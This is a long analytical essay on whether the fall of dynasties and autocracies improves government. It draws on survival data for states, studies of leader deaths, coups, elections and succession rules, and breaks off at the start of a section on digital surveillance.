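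MOROS has the same difficulty on a larger scale. Kemp relied on the dates that experts generally accept, but experts in different fields mean different things by the end of a state. Mycenaean Greece lost its government, writing, monumental building and much of its population. When a warlord takes over a working palace, little may change except the ruler. MOROS can record either event as the end of a state.

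The difference between a state and its ruling group matters a great deal for the theory of dynastic cycles, which is about ruling groups. When a corrupt family loses the throne and the tax offices keep working, one cycle is complete, but a dataset of states may not record any change.

### The 300-year limit in China

Chi Xu, one of Scheffer's co-authors, says in Washington State University's account of the study that Chinese dynasties of the past two thousand years lasted no more than about 300 years. He describes this as knowledge from middle-school textbooks and suggests that it reflects a general tendency of states to age.

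The list that Chen and colleagues used supports the number. Its longest-lived dynasties are the Qing at 295 years, the Tang at 289 and the Ming at 276. But the list separates the Western Han (231 years) from the Eastern Han (195) and the Northern Song (167) from the Southern Song (152), although the same family ruled before and after each split. Counted as one dynasty each, the Han lasted 426 years and the Song 319. The Zhou, who came before the period the list covers, reigned for almost eight centuries, though their kings had little power for much of that time.

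Even with the splits, the 300-year limit is poor evidence of ageing. If 31 dynasties have a constant risk of falling, whatever their age, and last 98 years on average, each has about a 4.6% chance of passing 300 years. The chance that none of them does is 0.954³¹, or about 23%. Ibn Khaldun's limit of 120 years fits the record less well, since ten of the 31 dynasties passed it.

### How decay could hide behind a constant hazard

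Suppose that half of all new states are fragile, with a hazard of 1% a year, and the other half are sturdy, with a hazard of 0.2%. The average hazard starts at 0.6%. After 200 years, 67% of the sturdy states survive but only 14% of the fragile ones, so the average hazard among the survivors is about 0.33%, even though no state has become safer. If researchers found that the average had stayed at 0.6%, the individual states must have been getting more fragile.

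*Frailty or resilience*, a study of health in medieval London, warns that hidden differences between people distort the death rates of a whole population. Similarly, fragile states may end first and leave sturdier ones behind, which could explain why the hazard that Scheffer and colleagues measured stops rising after two centuries. This process cannot explain the rise, because losing fragile states can only lower the average hazard. So if their data were complete, a rising hazard would be stronger evidence that states grow more fragile with age than a constant hazard would be that they don't.

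Endings can occur at a constant rate even among individuals who age. Haywood reports in *Here today, gone tomorrow* that the reigns of Chinese emperors from 221 BC to 1911 ended at a constant rate, with a half-life of ten years. The emperors aged, but some took the throne as children and others in middle age, and many lost it for reasons unrelated to their health.

A constant hazard would also count less against the idea of correction than against theories of steady decay. If every new emperor had the same small chance of being a disaster, and only disastrous emperors brought down their dynasties, then dynasties would fall at a roughly constant rate and every fall would remove a bad ruler. This fits the Mandate of Heaven rather well, since that doctrine never held that a dynasty must get worse with time. It conflicts with Ibn Khaldun's view that the founders' great-grandchildren were bound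 to be weaker than the founders.

The rising hazard does not fully fit Ibn Khaldun's theory either. If the risk levels off after 200 years, a state that has stood for 400 years is no more likely to fall soon than one that has stood for 200. Scheffer and colleagues suggest inequality and extractive institutions as causes, which could count as bad rule, but they also suggest environmental degradation, which has little to do with the character of rulers. Salt building up in irrigated fields, for example, would weaken a well-governed kingdom too.

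### Signs of decline before the end

A more direct approach is to look for decline while a state still stands. Ciliberti tracked each empire's estimated size by counting how many modern countries it covered. Empires that lasted less than three centuries typically grew to about one and a half times their starting size and stayed there until they fell. Only the longer-lived ones shrank noticeably before falling. He infers that most collapses came from rare outside shocks, such as a massive invasion or a climate crisis. But a state can decay before it loses much territory. The Ming still held most of China in the early 1640s, when they could no longer pay their soldiers on time.

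Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner (2026), in *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires*, argue that decline comes from the growing burden of administration. Their model of an empire's territory, *x*, is

d*x*/d*t* = *rx*(1 − e^(*αt*))

where *t* is the number of years since the empire's peak, *r* sets how fast it can expand and *α* is how fast the burden grows. Before the peak, *t* is negative and the empire expands. Afterwards, the burden outweighs the gains and the empire shrinks. The curve fits fourteen empires closely. For Britain, *α* is about 7% a year, and the number of British colonial officials grew at a similar rate, from roughly 1,000 in 1900 to nearly 18,000 posts in 1954.

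The fit is weaker evidence than it appears, because the equation makes every empire decline and all fourteen empires in the data had already declined. Roman and colleagues also removed some sudden losses from the data as probable quirks of record-keeping, including Portugal's loss of 90% of its territory between 1820 and 1822. Most of that loss was real, since Brazil declared independence in 1822. The same curve also fits Nazi Germany, which Allied armies destroyed, so a good fit doesn't show that an empire declined because of its age.

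Perhaps the best evidence of ageing comes from how quickly societies recover from shocks. Kemp describes studies of early farmers in Europe and of the Pueblo peoples of the American south-west, whose populations recovered more slowly from droughts and other shocks shortly before they collapsed. The Pueblo crises came around AD 700, 890, 1145 and 1285, on average about two centuries apart. These studies compare a society with its own past, so the result cannot come from short-lived states being missing from the records. But archaeologists do not usually class either group as a state, and the decay of a ruling house was probably not what slowed their recovery.

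## Are fallen rulers replaced by better ones?

Even if decay brings regimes down, their fall is a correction only if their successors govern better. The assumption that they do is the weakest part of the argument. Ibn Khaldun explained why conquerors win, but the toughness that helps them take power is not the same as skill in governing. Data from the past century allow a direct test, although most concern single leaders and modern regimes, and few concern dynasties.

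### Leaders who died in office

Coups are more common when the economy is doing badly, so comparing growth before and after a coup is misleading. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying leaders who died of natural causes or in accidents, because the timing of these deaths does not depend on the economy. They found 57 such deaths between 1945 and 2000 with enough economic data, and compared average growth in the five years before each death with average growth in the five years after.

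They then compared changes in growth around these deaths with the usual changes in the same countries, and found that the variance was 31% higher around the deaths. From this they estimated that a leader one standard deviation above average, or better than about five leaders in six, adds 1.5 percentage points a year to growth.

The figure for autocrats was 2.1 points, while the deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect. Jones and Olken think this is because parliaments and parties limit how much good or harm a democratic leader can do. Among autocrats, too, the effect was strong where there were no political parties and absent where there were. In China, growth averaged 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% after he died.

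Mao's case is not typical. Growth fell after a leader's death about as much as it rose, so the average change was almost exactly zero. If half of all deaths raised growth by two points and half lowered it by two, leaders would matter a great deal, but their deaths would bring no improvement on average. After the deaths of autocrats, growth rose by an average of 0.4 points, which could easily be due to chance. A leader's age and time in office did not predict whether growth would improve, which counts against the idea that individual rulers get worse the longer they stay.

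Natural deaths remove good and bad leaders alike, so a rebellion might do better if it selectively removes bad ones. Jones and Olken estimate that replacing an autocrat one standard deviation below average with an average one would make a country more than a fifth richer after ten years than it would otherwise have been. Replacing an average autocrat would bring no gain on average. The benefit of coups and revolts therefore depends largely on whether they remove the worst rulers or only the weakest.

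Economists disagree about whether autocrats affect growth more than democratic leaders do. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings estimated how much each national leader since 1950 had contributed to growth, and found that autocrats were no more likely than democrats to have a significant effect. Growth varies more in autocracies for many reasons, so an autocrat is more likely to have a spectacular record by luck. Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, reached the opposite conclusion. They measured how closely changes in growth matched leaders' terms, then shuffled the order of each country's leaders many times to see how close a match chance would produce. The real terms matched better than the shuffled ones, especially in autocracies.

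Dynasties offer another test, because kings inherited their thrones regardless of ability. In *History's Masters*, Ottinger and Voigtländer studied 339 monarchs in 13 European states between about 1000 and 1800. Generations of inbreeding had made some of these monarchs less able, and nobody at the time understood why. A ruler one standard deviation abler than another added about 16% more to his state's territory and 14% more to its urban population. These gains are a poor measure of good government, since land and towns taken from a neighbour are the neighbour's loss. But abler kings also kept better order and joined fewer international wars. A king's ability made almost no difference where a parliament could check him, so a country could protect itself from bad kings without overthrowing them.

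Carlos II, the last Habsburg king of Spain, was as inbred as the child of a brother and sister. When he died childless in 1700, the throne passed to the Bourbons, which set off a European war that lasted until 1714. The new dynasty gave Spain an able king, Carlos III, but he did not take the throne until 1759.

### What follows a fallen autocracy

In the data that Geddes and colleagues collected, more than half of fallen autocracies gave way to another autocracy, but the outcome varied greatly with how the regime ended. Fewer than one in five became democracies when a coup, uprising, insurgency or invasion brought them down, compared with almost three in four when the regime lost an election or its own leaders changed the rules. This does not prove that negotiation produces democracy, because rulers may be more willing to negotiate in countries that were likely to democratise anyway.

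Monarchies, the modern regimes most like Ibn Khaldun's dynasties, have the worst record. Autocratic monarchies ended in eight countries, and only Nepal's gave way to democracy. Long civil wars followed in Yemen, Ethiopia and Afghanistan, and Iraq went through a series of coups that led to Saddam Hussein's rule. Geddes and colleagues write that most people in these countries were arguably worse off afterwards. Some surviving monarchies had more oil money per person, though, so the fallen ones might not have done as well as the survivors even if their kings had stayed.

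A new autocracy can still be a great improvement. In Cambodia, the Khmer Rouge caused the deaths of well over a million people in less than four years. Vietnam invaded in December 1978 and drove them from power within weeks. The government Vietnam installed was another communist dictatorship, but it ended the mass killing.

Coups have become more likely to lead to democracy. Between 1950 and 1989, 14% of successful coups against dictatorships led to democracy within two years, compared with 40% between 1990 and 2015. But about half of the later coups set up a new dictatorship. On average, repression was higher in the year after coups of this kind than in the year before, whereas it fell after coups that led to democracy. In Guinea, Captain Dadis Camara seized power in December 2008, the day after the country's longtime dictator died. Some people welcomed him at first, but the following September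 his security forces killed more than 150 protesters.

Dahl and Gleditsch, in *Popular Mobilization Makes Democracy More Likely After a Coup*, argue that what follows a coup depends partly on whether ordinary people have mobilised. This may be because officers find it harder to keep power when crowds are already in the streets. In Portugal in 1974, huge crowds came out to support the soldiers who had overthrown the dictatorship, and the country held free elections a year later.

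Peaceful revolutions seem to reduce national income slightly, on average, in the short and medium term. Ustyuzhanin and Fain (2025), in *Short-Term Shocks, Long-Term Shifts*, found this by comparing countries that had mass nonviolent campaigns between 1950 and 2022 with similar countries that did not. Campaigns that brought democracy caused no medium-term loss, and the benefits may take longer to arrive. The paper cites an estimate by Acemoglu and colleagues that democratisation raises income per person by about 20% over 25 years.

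A country gets that gain only if it stays democratic. Tunisia's economy grew more slowly in the ten years after its 2011 revolution than in the ten years before. The economic crisis and a loss of trust in politicians then helped the president, Kais Saied, take power for himself.

*Revolutions as Structural Breaks* (Garoupa and Spruk, 2025) finds that Iran's 1979 revolution did lasting economic damage. It estimates what would have happened without the revolution by combining data from other countries into a "synthetic" Iran that matched the real one before 1979. The real Iran then fell behind in income, in the quality of its institutions and in legal limits on its rulers, and the gap persisted. Some of the economic damage came from the eight-year war that began when Iraq invaded in 1980. But the revolution was arguably responsible for part of that damage too, since Saddam Hussein attacked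 partly because he thought it had left Iran weak.

### Governments that narrowly lose elections

The best evidence that turnover improves government comes from elections. *Electoral Turnovers* (Marx, Pons and Rollet, 2025) covers 2,488 national elections held between 1946 and 2018. Because voters tend to throw governments out in bad times, the paper concentrates on close results. A government that loses by half a point has probably faced much the same conditions as one that wins by that margin. If countries where the government narrowly lost then do much better than countries where it narrowly won, the change of government is the likely cause.

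For each election, Marx and colleagues compared a country's average performance over the next four years with its performance in the year before. Their overall index, which combines the economy, human development and the quality of democracy, improved by 0.28 standard deviations more when the incumbent lost. Inflation fell and trade rose as a share of the economy, but income per person grew hardly any faster. People also perceived less corruption under the new governments, and this difference widened over the term.

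Some of this is weak evidence of better government. More trade does not always make people better off, and experts may rate a country as more democratic only because they have just seen a government lose. Incumbents in close races may also be unusually bad, and their challengers unusually good. Marx and colleagues also found benefits, though slightly smaller ones, when elections were less close.

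One explanation is that new leaders do better mainly because they want to be re-elected, while a government that has narrowly kept power may expect to lose the next election. A rebel who founds a dynasty has no such reason to govern well. The benefits of turnover also tended to be larger when the previous turnover was more recent, the opposite of what we would expect if governments got steadily worse the longer they stayed in office.

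### What dynastic change cost in China

An election costs almost nothing compared with a civil war. Chinese governments counted their subjects for tax purposes, and their registers appear to record catastrophic losses:

| Upheaval | People registered before | People registered after |
|---|---|---|
| Wang Mang's usurpation and the Han restoration | 59.6 million (AD 2) | 21.0 million (AD 57) |
| Fall of the Eastern Han | 56.5 million (157) | 16.2 million (280) |
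| An Lushan's rebellion against the Tang | 52.9 million (755) | 17.0 million (760) |

Much of this loss came from incomplete registration. The registered population rose from 21.0 million in AD 57 to 34.1 million in AD 75, or 2.7% a year. Farming societies before modern medicine rarely sustained even 1%, so officials must have been finding people they had previously missed. Some had fled to other provinces, and others had become tenants of landlords who hid them from the tax collector. The Tang dynasty survived An Lushan's rebellion but lost control of many of the districts that had sent in census returns.

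The real losses were still enormous. The historian Cao Shuji estimated that China's population fell from about 192 million in 1630 to 152 million in 1644, the year the Ming fell. Others put the loss from the whole transition to the Qing nearer 25 million. Historians cannot use the early Qing registers to decide between these estimates, because the registers list *ding* (about 10.6 million in 1651), which the historian Ping-ti Ho showed had become a unit of tax, not a count of people. Nor can historians say how many of the dead would have survived if the Ming had held on, since many people died from drought and epidemics rather than at the hands of armies.

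Some changes of dynasty were far less violent. In 960 a general named Zhao Kuangyin took the throne from a child emperor with hardly any bloodshed and founded the Song dynasty.

An invented example shows how many lives a new dynasty would have to save to make up for a bad transition. Suppose a war kills 15 million people out of 100 million, and the new government then prevents one death a year for every thousand people. Among 85 million survivors, that saves 85,000 lives a year, so it would take about 176 years to save as many people as the war killed. Population growth would shorten this somewhat. But the Chinese dynasties on the list that Chen and colleagues used lasted only about 98 years on average. If the new government prevented five deaths a year per thousand people instead, it would need only about 35 years.

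Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth for any Chinese dynasty. Usher's model suggests that death rates could also fall simply because each survivor had more land.

### Did ordinary people gain from collapse?

The historian Walter Scheidel argued in *The Great Leveler* (2017) that large falls in inequality have nearly always come from violence or disease. He lists state collapse as one cause. The rich lose most when a state collapses, because their wealth depends on offices, tax revenue and soldiers to protect their estates. Rebels captured the Tang capital in 880, and the violence of the following decades almost wiped out the great families that had dominated the government for centuries.

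Greater equality does not mean anyone is better off. If a landlord has 100 sacks of grain and nine peasants have 10 each, and a collapse leaves all ten with 8 each, inequality has disappeared but everyone is poorer. Scheidel acknowledged this and did not recommend collapse as a way to help the poor.

Luke Kemp, who compiled the MOROS dataset of states, argues in *Goliath's Curse* (2025) that early states and empires lived largely by extracting wealth from their subjects, and that many of those subjects did better once the state was gone. Written histories treat collapse as a disaster partly because elites wrote them. Skeletons suggest that people in much of western Europe grew taller after the Roman empire fell, which usually means they ate better or were ill less often. Kemp does not expect a modern collapse to help anyone, because few people today could feed themselves without trade and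 governments now have nuclear weapons.

Other evidence suggests that living standards fell. In *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005), the historian Bryan Ward-Perkins showed that good pottery and tiled roofs, which even some poor farmers had owned under Roman rule, became rare in much of the former western empire. Cattle also became smaller than they had been before the Romans came. People may have eaten better and owned less. But if they ate better because there were fewer of them, the taller skeletons do not show that the survivors' gains outweighed the deaths.

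Somalia's government collapsed in 1991. The economist Peter Leeson compared the last years of its dictatorship with 2000–2005 and found that most measures of welfare, including infant mortality, had improved. His comparison leaves out 1991 and 1992, when war and famine killed about 200,000 people or more.

Scheidel's critics also doubt that disaster reliably reduces inequality. The economic historian Guido Alfani found that the plague of 1630 did little to reduce inequality in northern Italy, although it killed perhaps a third of the people there. By then, wealthy families had found legal ways to keep their estates whole. Inequality fell in much of Latin America in the 2000s without any catastrophe.

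Even if Scheidel and Kemp are right about collapse, their argument does not easily apply to a change of dynasty, in which a new elite takes the old one's place. Within twenty years of the Norman conquest of England in 1066, William the Conqueror had given most of the English nobility's land to his followers. The peasants still owed rent and labour, but now to foreign lords.

### Rulers who fear being overthrown

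Popper thought the prospect of removal made governments behave better, and this could be true of autocracies too. If so, rebellion could do good even where rebels seldom govern well.

England in the 1830s provides some evidence that unrest can lead to reform without the regime falling. In the Swing riots, which began in 1830, farm labourers burned haystacks and smashed threshing machines. The economists Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found that places close to the riots were more likely to elect supporters of parliamentary reform the next year. The new parliament passed the Reform Act of 1832, which gave more men the vote.

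Failed uprisings sometimes win concessions as well. Ustyuzhanin and Fain write that Algeria's one-party government crushed mass protests in 1988 and then opened the political system, leading to the country's first multi-party parliamentary election in 1991. But the army refused to accept an Islamist victory, and a civil war followed. In Hong Kong, by contrast, the protests of 2019 and 2020 led to a national security law that severely restricted the press, the courts and the universities.

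Fear of losing power soon can also make a ruler greedy, because he has little reason to protect property or build anything that pays off slowly. Jones and Olken cite research by Clague and colleagues, who found that property and contract rights tend to improve the longer an autocrat has been in power. Ottinger and Voigtländer cite a similar finding by Besley and Reynal-Querol that, since 1875, economies with few limits on the ruler have grown faster under hereditary leaders than under others. This may be because a king hopes to leave the country to his children. Both findings are only correlations, and protecting property may itself help a ruler stay in power.

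In data from Geddes and colleagues, 27% of ousted leaders escaped death, prison and exile when one autocracy replaced another, compared with 60% when democracy followed. Several studies have found that dictators who fear such punishment are more likely to start wars. They also have good reason not to negotiate, which makes a violent end more likely.

In Equatorial Guinea, President Francisco Macías Nguema survived an alleged coup attempt in 1969 and then turned on real and imagined enemies. By the time his nephew overthrew him ten years later, perhaps a third of the population had died or fled.

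Fear of losing power probably improves a ruler's conduct only if good conduct would make him safer. Suppose that repairing a dyke costs a ruler 10 and brings in 1 a year in extra taxes while he stays in power. If his yearly risk of losing power is 5%, he can expect about 20 years of extra taxes, so the repair is worth making. If the risk is 13%, he can expect fewer than eight years, so it isn't. But if the repair would reduce his risk from 13% to 5%, because farmers rebel only when floods ruin them, he should make it. A ruler who mainly fears his own generals may do better to spend the money on their pay.

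## How do modern autocracies end, and why do some last?

Whether an autocrat is in more danger from his generals or his subjects depends partly on when he rules. The best record of how autocracies have fallen since 1946 is a dataset by Geddes and colleagues, which covers countries with more than a million people.

In the dataset, an autocracy starts when someone takes power without a reasonably fair and competitive election, when an elected government stops its rivals from competing (for instance, by arresting them), or when the army bans a popular party or dictates important policies. The regime ends when its leaders lose an election and let the winner take office, when they are removed by force and a different group takes over, or when the ruling group changes the rules about who can lead.

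Applying these rules takes some judgement. Officers and former officers governed Bolivia from 1964 to 1979, and a dataset that recorded only the leader's profession would show a single regime. Geddes and colleagues count three, because a junta replaced an alliance between one army faction and civilian groups in 1969, and Hugo Banzer's personal rule replaced the junta in 1971. Gabon is a harder case. The general who overthrew President Ali Bongo in 2023 led Bongo's guard and was reportedly his cousin, so researchers could reasonably disagree about whether the regime fell.

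### Fewer coups

*Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) extended the data to 2017. Coups ended about a third of the 198 regimes that fell between 1946 and 2000, and protests ended 16%. Of the regimes that fell between 2001 and 2017, coups ended only about 9% and protests ended 23%, the same share as elections. Many of those elections followed mass protests, so Frantz and colleagues call protest the main threat to autocracies today.

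The share of uprisings grew because coups became much rarer, while protesters overthrew autocracies about as often as before. Of the 198 regimes that fell in the earlier 55 years, a third fell to coups and 16% to uprisings, which is about 66 coups (1.2 a year) and 32 uprisings (0.6 a year). Only about forty regimes fell between 2001 and 2017, so the later shares represent perhaps four coups (0.2 a year) and nine or ten uprisings (still about 0.6 a year). One likely reason for the decline in coups is that the Cold War had ended, and a new junta could no longer count on a superpower to support it.

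Frantz and colleagues also report that the typical autocracy lasted about ten years before 2000 and has lasted almost 25 since. The risk that a regime falls in a given year seems to have changed much less. The original dataset contains 4,587 years of autocratic rule up to 2010. Perhaps 3,900 of those came before 2001, and 198 regimes fell in that time, so the risk was about 5% a year. For 2001–2017, Frantz and colleagues put it at 3.8%, leaving out foreign invasions. If each rate held steady, the average life of a regime would have risen only from 20 years to 26.

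Much of the difference may be due to when modern regimes began. Dozens of countries became independent in the 1950s and 1960s, and a regime that began in 1960 could not have lasted fifty years until 2010. Tunisia's regime, which began in 1956, and Libya's, which began in 1969, both fell in 2011.

Two of the regimes that Frantz and colleagues listed as still in power in 2017 fell in 2024. In Bangladesh, which they count as an autocracy from 2014, the prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, fled to India on 5 August after weeks of student-led protests. Her security forces had killed hundreds of people, but the army was unwilling to keep shooting to enforce a curfew. In Syria, where the Baath party had ruled since 1963, rebels began an offensive in late November and took Damascus on 8 December. Most government soldiers abandoned their posts, and other wars had distracted or weakened the government's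 allies, Russia, Iran and Hezbollah.

Under the dataset's categories, one of these cases would be an uprising and the other an insurgency, but in both the rulers fell when their own soldiers stopped fighting for them. The Syrian regime had survived huge protests in 2011 because most of its officers stayed loyal. This fits Popper's view that even a tyrant depends on his henchmen, so counting uprisings can lead readers to overestimate how much power the crowds had on their own.

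### Soldiers, strongmen, parties and kings

Geddes and colleagues classify autocracies mainly by who controls policy, the choice of leaders and the security forces. In a military regime, other officers can restrain the leader. In a personalist regime, one man makes the important decisions, whether or not he is an officer. Idi Amin of Uganda was a general, but they class his rule as personalist because he shut most of the army out of decisions. In the other main types, a party or a royal family is in control.

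The median autocracy in the data lasted 14 years. Military and personalist regimes had a median of 8 years, while party regimes and monarchies typically lasted more than 20. Monarchies are the least likely to end in any given year, but this may be partly because the weaker ones have already fallen. The monarchies of Egypt, Iraq, Libya, Ethiopia and Iran all fell between 1952 and 1979, and the number of ruling monarchies has barely changed since.

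Military and personalist regimes are both short-lived, but they end differently. Most military regimes give up power through elections or a change of rules. More than 80% of personalist regimes end by force, as do more than 60% of party regimes. Officers can return to their barracks and keep their careers, but personalist rulers have much more to lose. When they lose office, 69% of personalist rulers face exile, prison or death, compared with 37% of leaders in party regimes.

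After a transition to democracy, 80% of leaders from party regimes escape punishment, but only 36% of leaders from personalist regimes do. Geddes and colleagues suggest that personalist rulers leave behind no strong party or professional army that could enforce a promise of immunity. If so, a strongman would have good reason to distrust such a promise, even from opponents who meant to keep it. This matters more than it used to, because personalist regimes have become steadily more common since 1946 and by 2010 were about as numerous as party regimes.

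### Regimes that began in revolution

The political scientists Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way argued in *Revolution and Dictatorship* (2022) that a violent social revolution can produce an unusually durable autocracy. In such a revolution, a movement from below overthrows the old order and then tries to transform the state and society. They had already tested the idea with two colleagues in *Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability* (Lachapelle, Levitsky and colleagues, 2020). That study found that revolutionary autocracies lasted nearly 40 years on average and other autocracies 15, according to Inkstick's *Revolutions and Lasting Change Part II*.

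In their account, revolutionaries who seize land, attack churches or threaten their neighbours make powerful enemies, which often leads to civil war or invasion. A regime that survives the war has three advantages. Its leaders stick together because they have faced a common enemy. Its army and secret police grew out of the revolutionary movement, so they are strong and rarely attempt coups. The fighting has also destroyed the rival organisations that could have led an opposition.

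Making enemies is risky, however. Hungary's Soviet republic of 1919 lasted about four months before it lost a war with Romania. Other revolutionaries compromise early, which avoids a war but leaves them with weaker institutions. Bolivia's revolutionaries took power in 1952 and compromised with their opponents, and the army overthrew them in 1964.

Like Ibn Khaldun, Levitsky and Way hold that danger binds a group together and that cohesive groups are hard to beat. But Ibn Khaldun thought a group's solidarity began to weaken once it had won power, whereas Levitsky and Way think that the fighting after a revolution can strengthen it. They also give more weight to organisations that can outlast the founders' comradeship. Stalin had many of his fellow revolutionaries shot, much as Ibn Khaldun expected rulers to destroy their own kin. The Soviet regime still lasted until 1991, perhaps because the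 party and the police could run the country without the founders.

Dimitrov (2023), reviewing the book *Revolution and Dictatorship*, suggests another explanation, that communist rule itself may account for a good deal of the durability. Of the 20 revolutionary regimes the book covers, only six developed all three advantages: the Soviet Union, China, Vietnam, Cuba, Albania and Angola. Five were clearly communist, and many scholars would add Angola. The book also leaves out regimes under foreign control, including six communist governments in eastern Europe that did not come from revolutions of this kind. Dimitrov thinks most of those eastern European governments developed the same three advantages.

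Levitsky and Way reasonably reply that the eastern European governments fell in 1989 and 1990, once it was clear that Moscow would not send troops to save them, while China, Vietnam and Cuba survived the loss of Soviet support. But the Soviet Union and Albania also had all three advantages, and their communist parties still lost power in the early 1990s.

It is also hard to tell whether fighting makes a movement cohesive or only shows which movements already were. A party that can win a long guerrilla war probably had disciplined members to begin with. As with Ibn Khaldun's theory, a fair test would have to compare movements that were equally united at the start but later faced very different threats.

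### Choosing an heir

Even a united regime has to replace its leader eventually. Kokkonen and Sundell (2014), in *Delivering Stability*, describe two dangers for the ruler. If he names no heir, his supporters cannot be sure that anyone will reward their loyalty after he dies, so they may start backing possible successors while he is still alive. Naming an heir can avoid this, but it gives a powerful person a reason to want him dead.

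They argue that primogeniture, in which the eldest son inherits, is a good compromise because everyone knows who comes next and the heir is usually young enough to wait. Suppose a king of 52 and his heir will each die at 60. A son of 30 can wait eight years and then reign for 22, or seize the throne now and reign for 30. If a failed coup means death and he cares only about years on the throne, a coup is worth trying only if its chance of success is above 73% (22/30). A brother of 42 would reign for ten years if he waited or 18 if he seized power now, so his chance needs to be above only 56% (10/18).

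Kokkonen and Sundell tested this on 961 monarchs who ruled 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. They counted a monarch as overthrown if people inside the country deposed or murdered him, or if he died in a civil war.

| Rule of succession | Monarchs | Overthrown | Average reign | Average age gap to successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eldest son inherits | 451 | 16% | 21.6 years | 22.3 years |
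| Elites elect the monarch | 386 | 49% | 12.4 years | 15.3 years |
| Brother inherits | 124 | 57% | 9.1 years | 9.6 years |

Kings who were already secure may have found it easier to impose primogeniture, so the table alone does not show that the rule protected them. Kokkonen and Sundell partly dealt with this by comparing each state only with itself at other times. In that comparison, the risk to monarchs was about two-thirds lower under primogeniture than under election.

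One of the study's coding rules probably makes primogeniture look more successful than it was. A new succession law counted only if a succession followed it and the heir survived his first year on the throne. If a king tried to introduce primogeniture and rebels removed his son within a year, the failure was counted against the old system. Most states that changed their succession law were moving towards primogeniture, so the rule would favour it most.

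Primogeniture may also have helped states survive. All 11 of the states that never adopted it had lost their independence by the early nineteenth century, nine of them through conquest. Of the 19 that always used it, ten survived and only one was conquered. But geography may have mattered more than primogeniture, since many of the conquered states, such as Serbia, Bosnia and the Byzantine empire, were in the path of the Ottomans, who did not practise primogeniture either.

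In *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death*, Kokkonen and Sundell concede that passing the throne to the eldest son is a poor way to select rulers, but argue that uncertainty about the succession is worse. They cite the eleventh-century philosopher al-Ghazali, who held that a century of a sultan's tyranny does less harm than a year of tyranny by subjects over one another. His numbers are hard to defend, but if he was even roughly right, a country may be better off keeping a bad king than fighting over his replacement.

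### When dictators die in office

*Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe* (Opalo 2020) reproduces the summary of a study of 28 European states over 800 years. The study found that a monarch's natural death substantially raised the risk of civil war, but much less so where the eldest son inherited.

Modern autocracies seem more likely to survive when a leader dies naturally in office than when he leaves in another way. *When Dictators Die* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2016; summarised in Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?*) studied all 79 autocratic leaders who died naturally in office between 1946 and 2012. The regime was still in power the next year in 87% of cases and five years later in 76%. After other kinds of exit, such as coups, revolts and term limits, the figures were 43% and 32%.

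That comparison makes a leader's death look less dangerous to the regime than it is, because many coups and revolts remove the leader and the regime together. An ordinary year is a better baseline. If 5% of regimes fall in an ordinary year, about 77% would survive five years (0.95⁵). A leader's death therefore seems to more than double the risk in the first year, from 5% to 13%, but after five years the regime is about as likely to have survived as any other. The first-year increase is uncertain because it is based on about ten falls where four would be expected.

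Kendall-Taylor and Frantz attribute the calm to the fact that a dictator who dies in office has kept his supporters' loyalty to the end. These supporters have privileges to protect, so they usually agree on a successor quickly. When Islam Karimov of Uzbekistan died in 2016 after 25 years as president, the constitution gave power to the chairman of the senate, but the elite chose the prime minister without a visible struggle. Of the regimes where a strongman had ruled without a strong party or army, 22% collapsed when he died, compared with 6% of the others.

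Counting only leaders' deaths misses succession struggles that begin while the leader is still alive. In 2016 Good Authority named Zimbabwe as a country at higher risk if Robert Mugabe, then 92, died in office. But in November 2017 Mugabe dismissed his vice-president, Emmerson Mnangagwa, apparently to clear the way for his wife, and the army forced Mugabe out within weeks. Mnangagwa became president, and the same party stayed in power.

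### Would rulers who never aged last much longer?

A regime can survive its leader's death and still change direction. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) cites the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. Stalin died in March 1953, and within weeks his successors announced an amnesty that freed about a million prisoners. Mao died in September 1976, and within a few years China had begun to break up its collective farms.

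North Korea is an awkward case for Caplan because its system has changed far less than China's did, even though two of its leaders have died, in 1994 and 2011. Both times the successor was the dead man's son, whose claim to rule depended on his father's reputation. Stalin's and Mao's successors did not have this problem. Change can also come from sources other than new leaders. Caplan himself thought that Soviet party members lost faith in communism partly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier.

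Anders Sandberg's estimate seems to support the opposite view. According to Finnveden and colleagues, he calculated that ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only about four more years. The increase is small because most dictators lose power before old age can kill them.

Caplan and Sandberg can both be right, because an average can hide a large effect on a few dictators. Suppose one dictator in five dies of old age in office and would otherwise have ruled for another 20 years. Ending ageing would add 20 years to one reign in five and nothing to the others, which is four years on average. In Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's data, leaders who died in office had ruled for 16 years on average, so in this example their average reign would grow to 36 years.

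Those few rulers also matter most to Caplan's argument. In Meduza's *A very grim portrait* (2023), Frantz says that once a personalist leader has held power for about 20 years, death becomes the main way he leaves office. Stalin and Mao had each ruled for more than 25 years when they died. If they had stayed healthy, it is hard to see who would have removed them.

Sandberg estimated how long leaders stay in power, while Caplan was interested in what regimes believe and do. Four extra years for the average dictator would hardly matter to most countries, but 20 more years of Stalin would have mattered a great deal to the prisoners his successors released.

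Ending ageing could also change a ruler's risk of losing power through coups or desertion. The king's son in the earlier example was patient because his father would die in eight years. If the father never aged, the son might never inherit, so a risky coup would look more attractive. But courtiers sometimes desert an ailing ruler because he will not be around to reward them, and they would have less reason to desert one who stayed healthy. Sandberg's estimate could be too high or too low if it leaves out these effects.

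## Has digital surveillance made autocracies last longer?

Autocrats have always had to find out who was plotting against them, and this used to take many people. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about one spy for every 66 citizens, according to an estimate that Frantz and colleagues cite. In a country of 16 million people, that is roughly 240,000 spies. China would need about 21 million to match that ratio. Few dictatorships could recruit, train and pay so many people, or rely on their loyalty.

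Digital repression, which is the use of the internet, social media or AI to monitor, censor or control citizens, needs far fewer people than older methods. If it makes revolts and plots easier to stop, it should lower a regime's hazard rate. So far, the evidence that it reduces protest is stronger than the evidence that it keeps regimes in power.

### How it could keep a regime in power

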